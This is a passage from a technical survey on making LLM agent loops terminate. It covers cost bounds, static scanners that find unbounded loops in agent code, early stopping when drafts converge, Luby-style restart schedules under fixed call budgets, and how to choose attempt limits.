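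*λ_A* also bounds the cost of a run by n times the price of the most expensive call. For 20 passes at one cent per call, the bound is 20 cents. But a pass can include both a model call and a tool call, and the paper's test of the bound allows for two calls per pass. The bound must also use the highest price in the whole run, since the prompt can grow after each failure. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each failure adds 1,000, 20 attempts use 230,000 prompt tokens, compared with 40,000 if the prompt stayed the same length.

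Liu then built a tool that checks configuration files for missing parts, and ran it on 835 agent configurations from GitHub. It flagged 94.1% as "structurally incomplete", usually because they lacked a tool for ending the loop or a system prompt. Many of these agents define the missing part in Python code, so the figure isn't the share of agents that can run forever. Liu inspected 50 of the reported errors by hand, leaving out the framework CrewAI, and found that the part was really missing in 27, a precision of 54%. When the tool also read the Python code, precision rose to 96% on the same sample and 100% on a sample of 175. The larger sample included CrewAI, for which Liu relied on knowledge of the framework instead of inspecting each file.

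Of the 483 configurations without a tool for ending the loop, 300 used frameworks that handle stopping elsewhere and 95 had a step limit. The study's analysis tool could find no stopping mechanism in the other 88, which were 10.5% of all configurations. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of these are false alarms, but the study didn't run the agents to see whether they stopped.

### Missing and misplaced limits

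In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched agent code for loops without an effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, builds a graph of an agent's model calls, tool calls, stored data and loop conditions. It looks for cycles that repeat costly actions or keep adding to the stored data, and checks whether a limit covers each cycle. A language model then filters the candidates. IAL-Scan reported 74 unbounded loops in 6,549 repositories. By reading the code, the researchers confirmed 68 of these loops, in 47 projects.

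One of their examples lets a model search the web. In outline, the code is:

```
finish_reason := none
while finish_reason is none or "tool_calls":
    result := call the model with the messages
    finish_reason := the reason given in result
    for each tool call in result:
        if it is a web search:
            add result and a tool message to the messages
        else:
            leave the inner loop
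return result
```

When the model requests a search, the code adds two messages to the history and calls the model again. The outer loop ends only when the model returns a finish reason other than "tool_calls". If the probability of such a finish reason were at least 0.3 after every history, the loop would make at most about 3.3 calls on average. But the code doesn't guarantee any such minimum, and each search makes the next prompt longer.

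The code can also get stuck if the first tool that the model requests isn't a web search. It then leaves the inner loop without changing the messages. The outer condition still holds, so the code calls the model again with the same prompt. A deterministic model would make the same request forever.

To confirm a case, the reviewers required a repeated path that depends on outputs at run time and has no strong limit, but not an observed endless run. By this standard, a retry loop with p = 0.9 and no limit counts as a failure, although it stops after 1.1 attempts on average. The standard again assumes demonic choice, which is sensible for agents that read untrusted material. Of the 68 confirmed cases, 17 were retry loops. In one, a planner keeps requesting a plan from the model until the program can parse the answer and accept the plan.

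Limiting the turns in each launch of an agent doesn't bound the total number of turns if an outer loop keeps launching it. If both loops have limits, the limits multiply, so 20 launches of up to 10 turns each allow up to 200 turns. In all six of IAL-Scan's false alarms, Hou and colleagues found an effective limit that the tool had missed, such as a framework default of three iterations.

IAL-Scan also misses some unbounded loops. Alerts from two other methods led to seven more. Two repeat runs of the analysis found only 64 and 60 of the original 68 because the language model filtered the candidates differently. The affected projects make up 0.7% of the repositories, which is best read as a lower bound.

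### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

A fixed limit does not depend on what the model has written. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests a rule that does. One model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises. After each revision, the program measures the distance between the embeddings of the new draft and the previous one. The loop stops when this distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds at most.

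The paper's termination theorem depends entirely on the hard limit. In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed that revision was a contraction, meaning it brings any two drafts closer together and so leads to a single final answer. Shrivastava withdrew this claim for lack of evidence and now only conjectures that the distance doesn't increase on average. The data support the conjecture, since the distance tended to fall, although it fell at every step in only about 5% of runs.

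On 60 test questions, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than six full rounds, with almost no change in the average quality score. Returning the first draft used 86% fewer tokens, and its average score was slightly higher, so a limit of one would have been better for this task. The questions had short answers that often needed no revision, and a small language model did the scoring, so the result may not extend to longer work.

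Another version also asked a model to score every draft and stopped when the score no longer improved. It used 129% more tokens than the six-round loop without improving quality. Choosing the best-scoring draft after the run would have raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785, but none of the rules tested could identify that draft during the run.

### Restarting runs of unknown length

A scaffold can also limit the length of each run and start afresh when a run reaches the limit. With a fixed budget, shorter runs allow more tries but give each one less time. Suppose that a run finishes within 10 model calls with probability 20%, within 20 calls with probability 45%, within 30 with probability 55%, and within 60 with probability 60%. A budget of 60 calls then gives these results:

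| Use of 60 calls | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Six runs of 10 | 74% |
| Three runs of 20 | 83% |
| Two runs of 30 | 80% |
| One run of 60 | 60% |

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) studied the same choice without a limit on total time. If L is the length of an uninterrupted run and its distribution is known, the best plan is to give every run the same cutoff t, chosen to minimise

E[min(L, t)] / P(L ≤ t).

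The numerator is the average time spent on a run, and one divided by the denominator is the average number of runs needed.

For an unknown distribution, they proposed the schedule mentioned earlier for debugging loops, with runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The first 15 runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. Each length gets eight units of time in total, so the schedule spends a reasonable share of its time near the best cutoff, whatever that is. If the best plan takes time ℓ on average, this schedule takes at most a constant times ℓ·log ℓ on average for large ℓ. They also proved that no schedule can improve on this guarantee for every distribution by more than a constant factor.

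Not knowing the distribution can still mean making many more calls. Suppose a run finishes on its fifth call with probability 0.2 and otherwise never finishes. A cutoff of five calls gives an average total of 25 calls, while the schedule above, with one call as the unit, gives about 135.

A finite budget can make the schedule useless. In the same example, the first 14 runs use 24 calls and none lasts long enough to succeed, so the schedule never succeeds with a budget of 25 calls. Splitting that budget into five runs of five calls succeeds 67% of the time. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* points out that, in general, the guarantee on expected time doesn't tell an engineer how to divide a fixed budget. For any cutoff below the budget, an uninterrupted run does better under some distributions, such as one where every run finishes one call after the cutoff.

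The 1993 theorem also assumes that runs are independent and have the same length distribution, and that any run that finishes has the right answer. In its model, restarting loses only the time already spent. A coding agent can also lose useful work, which may be why uninterrupted runs did better in most of the replays by Srinivasan and colleagues. They also trained monitors to recognise failing runs from their first 20,000 tokens. Given a successful and a failed run on the same task, the monitors did no better than chance at picking the successful one.

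A restart can preserve some of the earlier run's work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) gives the new run the edits from the old one, which the agent can inspect, apply or discard. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, this raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it to 66.8%. Runs that share edits aren't independent, so the 1993 guarantee no longer applies.

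### Does a limit make almost-sure termination irrelevant?

If the only aim is to prevent endless runs, a loop with an attempt limit doesn't need a proof of almost-sure termination. The limited loop has the stronger property of certain termination, which can be proved by counting attempts, even when p is zero. An engineer with that aim should set a limit, check that it covers the whole loop, and add timeouts.

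But an engineer also wants the loop to succeed, and a loop with limit N fails with probability P(T > N). The unlimited loop terminates almost surely if and only if a high enough limit can bring this probability below any positive target. The limited loop's average number of attempts rises towards E[T] as N grows, so this average stays bounded if and only if E[T] is finite.

To keep the failure rate to 0.1%, a loop that passes each attempt with probability p = 0.1 needs a limit of 66 attempts. The earlier debugging loop, which passes attempt n with probability 1/(n + 1), needs a limit of 999. No limit is enough for the loop with probability 1/(n + 1)², because half of its runs never stop. With a limit of ten, the three loops fail 35%, 9% and 55% of the time, respectively, so the second would look better than the first in a short trial.

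An engineer therefore can't use the yes-or-no property to choose the limit. That choice requires estimates of p and of the tail of T, which take a lot of data. In the recorded runs that *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* analysed, restarting after 16 of 30 calls appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 percentage points and lower another's by 42.29. The apparent gain came from a single failed run. In the same paper, a strict statistical test was inconclusive for each of 103 comparisons between continuing and restarting.

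A limit also prevents engineers from collecting the data they need to improve it. If every run stops after 20 attempts, the records can't show how often the 21st would have passed. An engineer can let a small random sample of runs continue to a higher limit and record when each one passes. If the engineer picked promising runs instead, the later attempts would look more successful than they are.
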